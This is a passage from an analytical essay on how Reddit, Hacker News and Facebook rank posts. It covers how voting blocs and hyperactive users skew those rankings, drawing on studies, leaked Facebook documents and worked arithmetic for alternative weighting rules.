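A forum that had only just entered the top 300 held 30% of the most visible places, so its size did little to limit its reach. But this count does not measure the effect of pinning, because r/The_Donald was also meeting a demand for news of the shooting that r/news, the usual forum, was not. The moderators of r/news, themselves a very small group, had contributed to the result by deleting posts about it.

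### The changes of June and November 2016

Days after the shooting, Huffman announced a new rule for r/all. The more often a community already appeared in the list, the further Reddit would lower the hotness of its posts. ATTN:'s *Reddit Attempts to Stop the Trump Meme Brigade* (2016) quotes Huffman as saying that r/The_Donald's behaviour had not prompted the change but had "hastened its deployment".

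Huffman described the penalty only in words, but Reddit could apply such a rule within the hot formula by, for example, subtracting 0.05 from a post's score for each post from the same community already on the list. Because the score is logarithmic, each deduction multiplies the number of votes the next post needs by about 1.12. A community's first post would lose nothing, while its fifteenth would need five times as many votes as the first, or 25 times as many if the deduction were 0.1.

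The rule therefore limits how many places a community can take but not how high its best post can rank. ATTN: described an r/The_Donald post that still reached r/all after receiving more than 8,200 upvotes in two hours. The post showed swastikas and mocked Reddit's administrators, and many users saw it as a taunt about the new rule. A small deduction could hardly have kept a post with that many votes off r/all.

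At the end of November, Reddit banned r/The_Donald's pinned posts from r/all. The forum had used pinning to concentrate votes, and the June rule had only reduced the reward for doing so repeatedly. Members could still upvote the forum's other posts into r/all. Reddit also let users filter communities out of their own view of the page. Like Digg's replacement for the bury button, a filter changed the page only for the user who chose it.

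### Whether the changes worked

The effect of either change is hard to measure because there is no good before-and-after count of r/The_Donald's share of r/all. The June rule evidently did not satisfy Reddit, which acted against the same forum again five months later. In November, Huffman complained about pinning, which the June rule had left in place.

An observer writing for The Society Pages, a sociology site, gives the best description of what users saw after June. Reactions to the new rule were mostly favourable at first, but within weeks some users complained that posts stayed on r/all longer and new ones rose much more slowly. The observer also noticed more pornography. Of the top 100 posts one morning, 12 were pornographic, while only three were about news and three about politics.

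A likely reason is that the penalty applied to communities rather than subjects. Reddit had many pornographic forums, and each could place a post or two before losing much hotness. News came mainly from a few large forums, so a second or third important story on the same day started at a disadvantage. This explanation fits the rule, but the count covers a single morning and there is no earlier count to compare it with, so it can't show how much difference the rule made.

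A group could avoid a per-community penalty by splitting itself among several forums, just as one person can avoid a vote limit by opening several accounts. The penalty also doesn't account for how many people a community represents, whereas a proportional rule would give larger groups more places on the page. It protects variety but somewhat disadvantages large communities that have done nothing wrong.

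Members of r/The_Donald saw the changes as political censorship. After the November announcement, their moderators pinned a tweet that called the new restrictions a "soft quarantine". Huffman replied that the problem was some members' behaviour and how moderators handled it, not their politics. Reddit's leaders also said they had identified hundreds of the site's "most toxic users" and would warn or ban them. Many moderators of other forums wanted Reddit to close r/The_Donald because of harassment, which its own moderators denied encouraging. Huffman refused, saying the election had shown that some communities felt alienated and wanted to be heard.

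The charge is weak against the June rule, which applied to every community and would have restrained a dominant left-wing forum in the same way. It is stronger against the November ban, which applied to only one political forum. If pinning distorted r/all, Reddit could have excluded every community's pinned posts and avoided the question of motive. Huffman had also just admitted to secretly editing r/The_Donald posts that criticised him. That gave members good reason to doubt Reddit's explanation, though it does not show that the ban was political.

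### From one front page to many

In February 2017 Reddit introduced r/popular as the page for visitors who had not logged in. Until then, these visitors had seen a set of default communities that Reddit's staff had picked. According to Engadget's *Reddit mixes up its front page with new 'r/Popular' subreddit* (2017), this in effect let the staff decide what kind of content visitors saw. The new page drew on nearly all communities but left out some, particularly those with sexual or other adult content, which addressed one of the complaints about r/all.

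Reddit does not publish its current ranking code, so researchers must infer how it ranks posts from what appears on the page. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. They believe the hot score now probably combines a post's age and votes with how fast it attracts comments, and that Reddit adds some measures of quality.

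Among otherwise similar posts, one with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. A post twice as old had 39% lower odds. Gathering votes quickly still seems to have helped posts after the changes to the formula.

To look for cause and effect, Chan and colleagues compared posts of similar age, position, title and past comments. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up than those with fewer. Moving up at least one place, in turn, led to about 8% more comments in the next two minutes. Together, these results describe a feedback loop between comments and rank. The first result is less certain than the second because the researchers did not match posts on votes. Comments and votes often surge together, so votes could have caused some of the climb.

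If comments do raise a post, the Digg Patriots' rule against commenting on liberal posts would probably have made sense on r/popular. But the audit found little evidence that hostile comments help more than others, since a higher proportion of toxic or deleted comments had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down.

In December 2025 Huffman announced that Reddit would stop using r/popular as its default feed. He wrote in Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that the page was supposed to show what was most popular on the site, but really showed what the most active users liked. He was admitting that hyperactive users could shape the page without any forum organising them. The Verge's *Reddit’s CEO says r/popular ‘sucks,’ and it’s going away* reported that Reddit was also preparing to limit how many high-traffic communities one person could moderate.

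In October 2026 Reddit announced separate "For You" and "Following" feeds. "For You" mixes posts from communities a user has joined with recommendations based on the user's interests and activity (Slashdot, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*, 2026). "Following" shows posts from communities the user has joined (Bell, *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations*, 2026).

Personal feeds make it harder for one community to put the same post in front of everyone. Very active users may still have influence, though, because a system that recommends posts partly based on past votes would still favour what those users like. Personal feeds also make dominance harder to detect. In 2016 anyone could open Reddit's list of top posts and count how many came from r/The_Donald, but no outsider can do that across millions of private feeds.

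## Hacker News: how far votes measure quality

Hacker News still shows everyone the same front page, an approach Reddit is moving away from. The start-up investor Y Combinator owns the site, where users submit and discuss links, mostly about programming and technology. They can upvote a story but not downvote it. Because the page and the vote counts are public, outsiders have been able to study whether the stories with the most votes are the ones readers would like best.

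### The ranking formula

Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days. Their order mostly followed a formula from the site's published code:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

The formula subtracts the one vote that every story starts with, and the penalty term is 1 for most stories. An earlier post on the same blog, *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009), explains that age has more effect than votes because the exponent on age is above one and the exponent on votes is below one.

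A story with ten net votes after one hour scores 10^0.8 / 3^1.8, or about 0.87. To have the same score after eight hours, it would need about 150 net votes. Reddit's hot formula would require only 36. Lobsters, a similar site whose open code Raykar explains in *How the Lobsters front page works*, would require about 22, leaving aside votes on comments. Early votes therefore count for more on Hacker News than on the other two sites. The decay slows later, so a 31-hour-old story needs only 71% more votes to match a 24-hour-old one.

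### Flags, penalties and moderators

Besides votes and age, the Hacker News FAQ lists five factors that affect ranking: flags from users, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights for particular accounts or sites, and action by moderators. Hacker News keeps many of the details private, but outsiders have inferred some of them by looking for stories that rank lower than the formula predicts.

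Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried a penalty. A penalty of 0.4 has the same effect as reducing each vote to about a third of a vote. Many well-known sites, including YouTube and The Guardian, seemed to receive penalties automatically. The moderator dang later confirmed this in general terms, writing in *Show HN* (2021) that the site gives most large media outlets less weight by default.

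Shirriff also inferred that a story suffers a severe penalty once it has at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. One story fell from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments. If this is right, opponents could push a story down the rankings by arguing in its comments. The Digg Patriots believed that comments had the opposite effect on Digg.

Hacker News users with at least 31 points of "karma", roughly the net votes on their own posts, can flag a story as unsuitable. According to the moderator dang, flags lower a story's rank, and enough of them hide it from most users. Other users can "vouch" for a hidden story to restore it. *An Update on Hacker News* (Altman, 2014) says that moderators review flags and take flagging privileges away from people who misuse them.

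A flag can still work much like Digg's bury button. *Analyzing HN* (2017) lists stories with 12 to 33 points that flags had removed for reasons its author considered doubtful, and argues that users use flags in place of the missing downvote.

In *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, a discussion that edwintorok opened in 2014, users debated an article that accused the site's algorithm of penalising stories about social issues. A moderator replied that the code ignored a story's subject, apart from temporary penalties on a few topics that had flooded the site, and that flags and voting-ring detection explained most of the effect. Critics answered that flags are part of the system, so if users flag these stories more often, the system does penalise them. Both accounts are accurate. The moderator also said that controversial stories attract many upvotes as well as many flags, which means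 that people who want a story gone can prevail over a larger number who want to read it.

Hacker News calls a voting bloc a "voting ring". It forbids users to ask for upvotes and penalises stories, accounts and sites that break the rule, but it does not publish how its software detects rings. The software makes mistakes. Minutes after Shirriff's article reached the front page, a penalty of 0.2 pushed it off. It would otherwise have ranked fifth, and Shirriff later heard that the detector had reacted in error. In March 2026 the detector kept a story about a Y Combinator start-up off the front page until moderators removed the penalty, as dang explained. These cases became known because someone complained or investigated. Outsiders cannot tell how often the detector is wrong or how many real rings it misses.

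### Music Lab and the role of luck

Even without voting rings, the best posts might not rank highest, because honest votes also depend on earlier votes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much this matters in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

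The researchers ran the experiment twice. Each time they assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw no download counts, and divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Participants in a world could see how many times others in that world had already downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could compare how popular each song became across the eight worlds. They used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as the measure of its quality.

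In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so download counts could affect choices only through herding. In the second, the site listed the most downloaded songs first. In both experiments, the leading songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so ordinary chance could not account for all the variation.

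Both effects were larger in the second experiment. This is consistent with a feedback loop between rank and popularity, but the comparison is imperfect because the page layout had also changed and the proportion of women among the participants had risen from 36% to 74%.

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. They expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

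A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, shows how a voting bloc could exploit this. The researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared popular, and let 12,207 participants choose among them. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A bloc may therefore need only enough votes to make a post look popular to later readers.

### How closely popularity follows quality

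Music Lab could measure quality because it had an independent group, which real sites lack. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) estimated quality from ordinary voting data. It defined a story's quality as the score it would have received if each story had been seen by the same number of people, without their seeing earlier votes.

Stoddard recorded the votes and positions of stories on Hacker News and five Reddit forums every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. A statistical model then estimated the votes that a story should receive in each interval:

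expected votes = exp(p + q + a × age + s × log(score))

Here p is the effect of the story's position, q is the effect of the story itself, and a and s measure the effects of age and the displayed score. The model can separate p from q because stories change position. Suppose a typical story gets eight votes in ten minutes at position 5 and two at position 40. A story that gets 12 at position 5 and three at position 40 gets 1.5 times the usual number of votes at both positions, so the model attributes that factor to the story rather than its position.

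To check the method, Stoddard applied it to the eight Music Lab worlds and used the results to predict downloads in the independent group. The predictions explained 80% of the variation in downloads between songs.

Popularity followed estimated quality fairly closely. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.80 on Hacker News, between 0.54 and 0.75 on the Reddit forums, and 0.57 for Music Lab. Mediocre stories seldom became the most popular, and good ones seldom ended with low scores. But some of this agreement comes from the method, because the same votes determine both a story's popularity and its estimated quality.

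A larger problem is that the study could only include stories that had received some attention. Users submitted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News in the period, but only 1,500 entered the main ranking. Stoddard suggested that popularity works in two stages. In the first, many stories disappear whatever their quality. Among those that survive, relative popularity is a good guide to relative quality.

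The first stage depends heavily on luck. To measure this, Stoddard selected stories that entered the ranking with exactly three upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. They had almost the same score, so where they started depended on the strength of the other stories at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with five for the second page and four for the third. Few people look beyond the first page, and one or two extra votes at the right moment could decide which page a story started on.

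The same story can receive very different numbers of votes when users submit it more than once. In *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News*, Social Protocols, a group that experiments with online voting, gives the example of "The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI", which users submitted three times in two days. The first two submissions received six votes in total, and the third received 437. We can't tell from one extreme example how often this happens, but many posts on Reddit also become popular only after someone resubmits them. Stoddard found that, of the videos with over a million YouTube views that became popular on the forum r/videos, only 59% did so on their first submission.

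### The upvote rate

Social Protocols runs Quality News, an alternative version of the Hacker News front page that shows an "upvote rate" beside each story. This rate is the story's votes divided by the number an average story would have received with the same exposure.

To estimate the second number, the group recorded what share of the site's votes went to each position over several months. The top story received 10.2% of all votes on average, the tenth 2.4% and the fortieth 0.4%. Multiplying a position's share by the total number of votes cast on the site gives the expected votes for a story in that position. Counting votes rather than hours also adjusts for quiet periods, when even a good story gets few votes.

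Suppose that users cast 500 votes across the site while three stories of the same age hold these positions:

| Story | Position | Expected votes | Actual votes | Upvote rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 51 | 40 | 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 40 | 3.3 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C, with 30 more votes from a bloc | 40 | 2 | 32 | 16.0 |

Stories A and B have equal votes, so the Hacker News formula gives them equal scores. But A had over four times B's exposure and received fewer votes than an average story would have with that exposure. Ranking by upvote rate would put B well ahead. Social Protocols proposed replacing the vote count in the formula with the upvote rate multiplied by the story's age, and asked Hacker News to try this on an alternative front page. The group could not simulate the result because it had no data on flags or moderators' decisions.

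The expected votes are probably too high for the top positions. Stories reach those positions partly because they are good, so the average number of votes there reflects their appeal as well as their position. Stoddard's model reduces this problem by following each story as it changes position.

A more serious limit is that the upvote rate, like any correction for exposure, ignores who voted. In the last row of the table, 30 votes from a bloc raise both C's vote count and its upvote rate 16-fold. The correction can even help the bloc, because it gives more weight to votes for stories that few people have seen. C still trails B by vote count, 32 to 40, but is far ahead by upvote rate.

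Social Protocols reduces such extremes by adding 2.3 to both the actual and the expected votes. This lowers C's rate from 16 to 8, but it also lowers B's to 3, so C still ranks above B.

The bloc's advantage should fade once ordinary readers see the story. If C moves up and gets another 50 votes where 50 are expected, its adjusted rate drops to about 1.6. With a simple vote count, the bloc's 30 votes would remain an advantage. Social Protocols also suggested counting only recent votes, so a bloc would have to keep adding new ones. Neither feature stops a bloc from getting a weak story onto the front page for a while, and a large bloc could keep it there.

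### The cost of testing new posts

The upvote rate is reliable only when enough people have seen a post. To find out whether a new post is good, the site therefore has to show it to readers, most of whom will see something worse than the site could have shown them. Ranking by popularity avoids this problem by using votes already cast, but a post that gets few early votes by chance may never be shown to enough readers to recover. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

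Suppose that 1% of readers upvote an average story and 2% upvote a good one. After 100 views, the average story should have about one vote and the good one about two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. After 1,000 views, they should have about 10 and 20. Users submitted roughly 400 stories a day during Stoddard's study, so showing each one 1,000 times would have taken 400,000 views a day. Stoddard put the site's traffic in December 2014 at 3.25 million page views, or about 105,000 a day. Even if all of those had been views of the front page, untested stories would have needed about four of its 30 places.

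Miller (2015), in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, adapted the earlier model of Reddit to a site without downvotes. It needs no test places, because it estimates from a story's age how many people have seen it. If each reader returns λ times an hour on average, the share of the site's N readers who have seen a story after t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). With U upvotes, the chance that a reader likes the story is

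p = U / (N(1 − e^(−λt)))

As in the Reddit model, the expected benefit of showing the story is p × e^(−λt). N is the same for every story and does not affect the order, so the site can rank stories by

U / (e^(λt) − 1)

If readers return every four hours, a story with ten votes after one hour ranks equally with one that has about 225 votes after eight hours. This decay is steeper than Hacker News's, and it follows from stated assumptions about readers, unlike the usual formulas, which Miller considered "hand-me-down". But the model assumes that every visitor sees every story. It therefore ranks a story that spent eight hours where hardly anyone looks as if most readers had seen it and chosen not to upvote it. Leaving out whether people saw a story makes the calculation easier, but it also means the ranking does not correct for bad luck, as the upvote rate would.

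Hacker News once tried exploring by placing random new stories on its front page. dang recalled that it was "a disaster", because most new submissions are poor and readers were annoyed to find them there. Telling them that the site was only testing the stories did not help. dang gave no figures, and a trial with fewer or better-labelled stories might have gone differently.

Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, suggest gentler forms of exploration, such as adding random noise to each item's popularity score. Their essay is about academic search engines such as Google Scholar, where papers with many citations appear first and so attract more citations. They acknowledge that this helps give researchers the common references they need, but argue that it hides unusual work.

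Suppose one post has 20 votes and another has 16, and the site adds a separate random number between zero and ten to each. The second post will then rank first about 18% of the time. If it had only five votes, it would never rank first. Moderate noise can therefore break the feedback loop between close competitors, but it does little for a post that nobody has seen, and a bloc can overcome it with a few more votes.

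Dunivin and Smaldino would also let users decide how much weight to give popularity in their own results. They expect that most people would not bother, though specialists might. This would be hard to combine with a front page that is the same for everyone, and readers who kept the default settings would still see whatever the most active voters promoted.

### Judging quality directly

Editors can assess a post without waiting for votes. After the failed experiment with random stories, Hacker News adopted a compromise between editing and voting. Since late 2014, moderators and a few reviewers have searched old submissions for good stories that readers overlooked, and put them in a "second-chance pool". Software picks stories at random from this pool and places them low on the front page. According to dang, this guarantees a story a few minutes of attention, after which it stays only if readers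 upvote it.

This makes exploration more efficient because readers test only stories that someone has already judged promising. When a user asked in 2021 how much of the front page came from the pool and a related list of invited resubmissions, dang counted nine of the 30 stories. The count covers one moment, but it suggests that a handful of people had considerable influence over what readers saw.

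An AI model could read every submission before any person did. dang wrote in 2021 that every software filter the site had tried let through too many unsuitable stories, but language models have improved so much since then that those failures are weak evidence about what they could do now. Dunivin and Smaldino reject the use of language models as "oracles that replace reading", and cite a warning that AI summaries can make search results more alike. They would rather have a model turn a request such as "less popular" into search settings and let the reader judge the results.

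A voting bloc cannot outvote an editor or an AI model, but the main objection to using either is that it gives power to whoever defines quality. Hacker News's standard is whether a story satisfies "intellectual curiosity", and its moderators decide which stories do. With an AI model, the people who train it and write its instructions would hold that power. Any bias in the model would also affect every post in the same direction, while many separate human judges would at least make different mistakes.

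Ranking by votes does not avoid this problem entirely, since somebody has to choose the formula and the penalties. But outsiders can check votes against a formula, as Shirriff did, more easily than they can check an editor's taste. *Analyzing HN* therefore asked the site for a public log of moderators' actions. The moderators replied that explaining every decision would take too much work and that they preferred to answer specific questions.

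Hacker News planned to let any user nominate stories for the second-chance pool but had not done so by 2021. According to dang, whenever the site opened such a system to everyone, people overwhelmed it with attempts to promote their own work.

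## Facebook: hyperactive users and the plan to reduce their weight

Facebook's hyperactive users like, share and comment so much more than everyone else that they can influence what others see without coordinating. The Digg Patriots, by contrast, used a mailing list to agree on their targets, and r/The_Donald's moderators chose which posts to pin. In 2017 a team at Facebook proposed giving hyperactive users less weight. Senior executives objected, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved a much weaker version.

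### The "meaningful social interactions" score

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a different list of posts. In January 2018 the head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that it would put friends and family ahead of public content and favour posts that start conversations. Facebook measured its progress by giving points to each interaction, and called the total "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported the starting weights from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had leaked:

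| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens" (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

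Suppose someone writes two posts. A hundred friends like the first, and two strangers argue under the second, writing ten significant comments each. If friends' likes count in full, the first post earns 100 points. At 30 points per comment and a multiplier of 0.3 for strangers, the second earns 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points from only two people.

Facebook's software ordered the feed by predicting how much interaction each post would produce, much as X's software predicts replies and reposts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a component called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it.

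Facebook chose the weights in little over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful, and it used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving extra likes and comments. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which is different from how much readers valued the post. Facebook had a commercial reason to keep people posting, since comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017. Hagey and Horwitz found that the new score slowed the fall in comments.

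It also rewarded posts that people disliked. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Zuckerberg had encouraged users to put an angry face on such posts, but each angry face earned five times as many points as a like. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, a list mocking white people, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. The party was describing its own motives, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

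Facebook revised the score several times. In spring 2020 it removed downstream MSI for political and health information, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would lower engagement. Later that year Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction, already down to 1.5 points, to zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

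Most of these revisions changed the weight of a type of reaction, not how much any one person could contribute. An exception is a plan to leave "excessive comments" out of the metric, which appears in the list of leaked documents that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

Changing the weights does little to reduce hyperactive users' influence if they lead in every type of reaction. For example, if they give half of the likes, half of the shares and half of the comments, they supply half of the points whatever each reaction is worth. Nathaniel Lubin, a former White House digital strategist who studied Facebook's most active users, made this argument in an interview for WNYC's *Facebook's 'Superusers'*. He said that adjusting the weights mostly reorders posts "among the same set of users".

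### How few people make most of the public interactions

Lubin's evidence came from a study of public activity in 2020 on the 500 American Facebook pages with the most engagement. Hindman, Lubin and Davis (2022) described the study, which covered 52 million users, in *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, an article in The Atlantic. Quay reports in *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* that the most active 3% of users made 52% of the likes, shares, other reactions and comments. On average, these users were therefore about 35 times as active as the other 97%.

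The researchers also examined the most active 1% of a random sample of 30,000 users, or 300 people. Of these, 219 had posted at least 25 public comments in two months. The researchers judged that 68% of the 219 had spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on their enemies, and most of those had done several of these things. Because the 68% combines all these behaviors, it can't be used to tell how many people wished violence on their enemies and how many only reposted the same link too often.

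The researchers chose the pages because they had the most engagement, and political pages were over-represented among them. Activity on those pages may be more concentrated than activity among friends, which the study did not cover. Like the Naver data, the records leave out people who only read.

The main limitation is that the researchers could see who reacted but not what appeared in anyone's feed, so they inferred the effect on other users from details about ranking in the leaked documents. Lubin acknowledged that they did not know exactly how the algorithms worked. Facebook disputed the inference, saying that "Ranking is optimized for what we predict each person wants to see", not for what the most active users do.

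German data show a similar concentration. *Individual users' participation on political Facebook pages* covers more than 2.5 million users who interacted with 320 pages of major German parties in 2017, an election year. Many of them took part only once. Most of the comments came from a much more active group, whose members used many different pages, sometimes those of more than one party.

People who comment on rival parties' pages may be there to argue. If so, they would be unlikely to act as a voting bloc, but their arguments could still promote a post under Facebook's score.

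### What a recommender learns from its most active users

Facebook's reply to Hindman and colleagues leaves open whose behavior its predictions are based on. A system can learn to predict what one person wants mainly from the behavior of other people.

A common method, collaborative filtering, gives every user u a list of numbers aᵤ that represents their tastes, and every post i a list bᵢ that represents its appeal. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted interest. During training, software adjusts all the numbers to make the total error on past behaviour as small as possible:

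total error = Σ (yᵤᵢ − aᵤ · bᵢ)²

Here yᵤᵢ is what user u actually did with post i, and the sum has one term for each recorded action. Someone with 1,500 actions contributes 1,500 terms and someone with 15 contributes 15, so fitting the active user well improves the total much more. If 3% of users supply 52% of the actions, they also supply 52% of the terms.

Each user has their own list aᵤ, but all users share the lists for posts. A person who rarely reacts therefore gets recommendations that rely on patterns learned mostly from people who react constantly. Those recommendations may be good if the two groups have similar tastes, but they will be worse if the active users want something different, as the hyperactive accounts at Facebook apparently did.

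Simpler recommenders can give hyperactive users even more weight. Suppose a site recommends posts by counting, for each pair of posts, how many people liked both. A user who has liked 15 posts adds to the counts for 105 pairs. A user who has liked 1,500 adds to the counts for 1,124,250 pairs, over 10,000 times as many for 100 times the activity.

In *Political communication on social media* (2020), Papakyriakopoulos, Medina Serrano and Hegelich tested whether hyperactive users change what recommender systems suggest. They define hyperactive users as people who are "over-proportionally active in relation to the mean". This definition depends only on the amount of activity, so it covers enthusiasts, paid campaigners and automated accounts. Faszination Forschung's *Campaign 4.0* (2017), which draws on Hegelich's research, mentions German accounts that had each posted 15,000 comments against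 refugees.

The researchers first studied German parties' Facebook posts and the comments and likes users left on them, using software to sort the posts and comments by topic. Hyperactive users acted as opinion leaders and influenced which subjects people discussed, so the comments gave a distorted picture of public opinion. *Distorting Political Communication* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had warned that recommenders might reproduce this distortion.

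To check, they trained collaborative-filtering and deep-learning recommenders on simulated political networks. The models recommended different content when the training data or the method accounted for hyperactive behaviour. The researchers could also manipulate the recommendations by placing hyperactive users at chosen points in the network.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it does not show how strong the effect was on Facebook, which used different models and data. A change in recommendations also does not show that readers would have preferred the new ones.

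*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described a 2016 internal Facebook presentation that reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. A subset of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence in those groups. The presentation also attributed 64% of the times people joined extremist groups to Facebook's recommendations.

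### Sparing Sharing

In January 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had previously run Netflix's recommendation system, took charge of the News Feed integrity team, which worked to reduce fake news, spam and clickbait. The team soon found that a small number of very partisan users accounted for a disproportionate share of the bad behaviour.

Hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average. Some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were automated or shared by people working in shifts. Horwitz and Seetharaman explained that, under Facebook's measures, someone who interacted with 1,500 pieces of content had more influence than someone who interacted with 15.

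Uribe's team proposed a change called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. The team expected the change to affect content popular with the far right and far left the most, and to give users in the middle more influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought the change would make the site harder to manipulate through spam or coordinated campaigns such as Russia's in 2016.

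Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, and other executives objected that the change could hurt innocent enthusiasts. According to people who heard the discussion, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared prolifically to sell cookies. Kaplan later could not recall using the example but remembered worrying about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

The example is weaker than it sounds, because the proposal applied to content that hyperactive users favoured disproportionately. Suppose hyperactive users supply half of the reactions to a typical post. If 20 scouts and 60 neighbours react to a post about cookies, the scouts supply only a quarter of the reactions, so the post should keep its reach. It would lose reach if almost all the reactions came from scouts, but then there would be little sign that other people wanted to see it.

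Kaplan's concern about publishers is harder to dismiss. A small publication might have readers who share a lot because they care about its subject, and a rule based only on activity cannot distinguish them from spammers. Facebook would have had to either accept some losses of this kind or examine what people were sharing, which would have exposed it to accusations of judging content.

The other objection was political. Facebook's researchers had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative content more. Republicans were already accusing the company of bias. Uribe acknowledged that proposals like Sparing Sharing affected American conservatives more, but said the opposite was true in other countries. If so, the uneven effect came from who was most active in each country rather than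 from a bias in the rule.

Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. For example, if the full version would have reduced a post's reach by half, the approved one might have reduced it by a tenth. He also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left Facebook within the year, frustrated by executives' focus on how such changes would affect American politics.

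Horwitz and Seetharaman give no measurements of the weakened rule's effects. They list as a partial success a related effort to promote news that drew engagement from a broad range of users, not only partisans.

### Demoting links from the most prolific sharers

Facebook announced a narrower measure against hyperactive users on 30 June 2017. In *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed*, Mosseri wrote that a "tiny group" of people routinely shared vast numbers of public posts, and that their links tended to lead to clickbait, sensationalism and misinformation. Facebook said it would lower the rank of links that this group shared more often than regular sharers did.

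Reuters' *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017) put the threshold at more than 50 posts a day and the share of people affected at about 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of Facebook's two billion monthly users, about two million people were affected. The announcement came a few months after Uribe began pushing for action on hyperactive users. The measure may have come out of the same work, but Horwitz and Seetharaman do not connect the two.

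Like Sparing Sharing, the rule used the behaviour of very active people to judge what they shared, but it covered much less. It applied only to links to individual pages, such as news articles, and not to photos, videos, status updates or whole websites. It also looked only at people who posted a great deal, so it would have missed someone who liked or commented on hundreds of posts a day without sharing any.

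A fixed threshold is easy to explain and affects few people, but is also easy to avoid. A person who shares 49 posts a day stays below it while sharing almost 1,500 a month. If a rule instead gradually reduces the value of each further action, users can't keep full influence by staying just below a limit.

### The arithmetic of per-user weighting

Under per-user weighting, each further action by the same user adds less to the ranking. Sparing Sharing acted on content instead, and Facebook did not publish its formula, but the reported figures of 1,500 and 15 actions are useful for comparing possible rules.

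If every action counts equally, a user's total influence is proportional to their number of actions, n, so the user with 1,500 actions has 100 times the influence of the user with 15. If total influence is the square root of n instead, the ratio is 10 to 1. Under log(1 + n), it falls to about 2.6 to 1.

A site can apply the square-root rule by multiplying each action by 1/√n, where n is the user's number of actions. A like from the user with 1,500 actions then counts for about 0.026 and a like from the user with 15 counts for about 0.26, so ten likes from very active users equal one from an ordinary user.

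This weighting can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose post A gets 60 likes from users with 1,500 actions and 10 from users with 15, while post B gets 10 from the first group and 20 from the second. A simple count puts A ahead, 70 to 30. With weighting, a like from the more active group counts a tenth as much as one from the other group, so A scores 6 + 10 = 16 and B scores 1 + 20 = 21. B now ranks first because more ordinary users liked it.

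The same weights can be used to train a recommender. Multiplying each term in the total error by 1/√n makes the active user count 10 times as much as the ordinary one, instead of 100 times as much. Multiplying by 1/n would make them count equally.

A hypothetical example with two camps of 1,000 people each helps in assessing the political objection. In the first camp 30 people take 1,500 actions each, in the second only 10 do, and everyone else takes 15. If every action counts equally, the first camp has 67% of the influence with half of the people. The square-root rule reduces its share to 54%.

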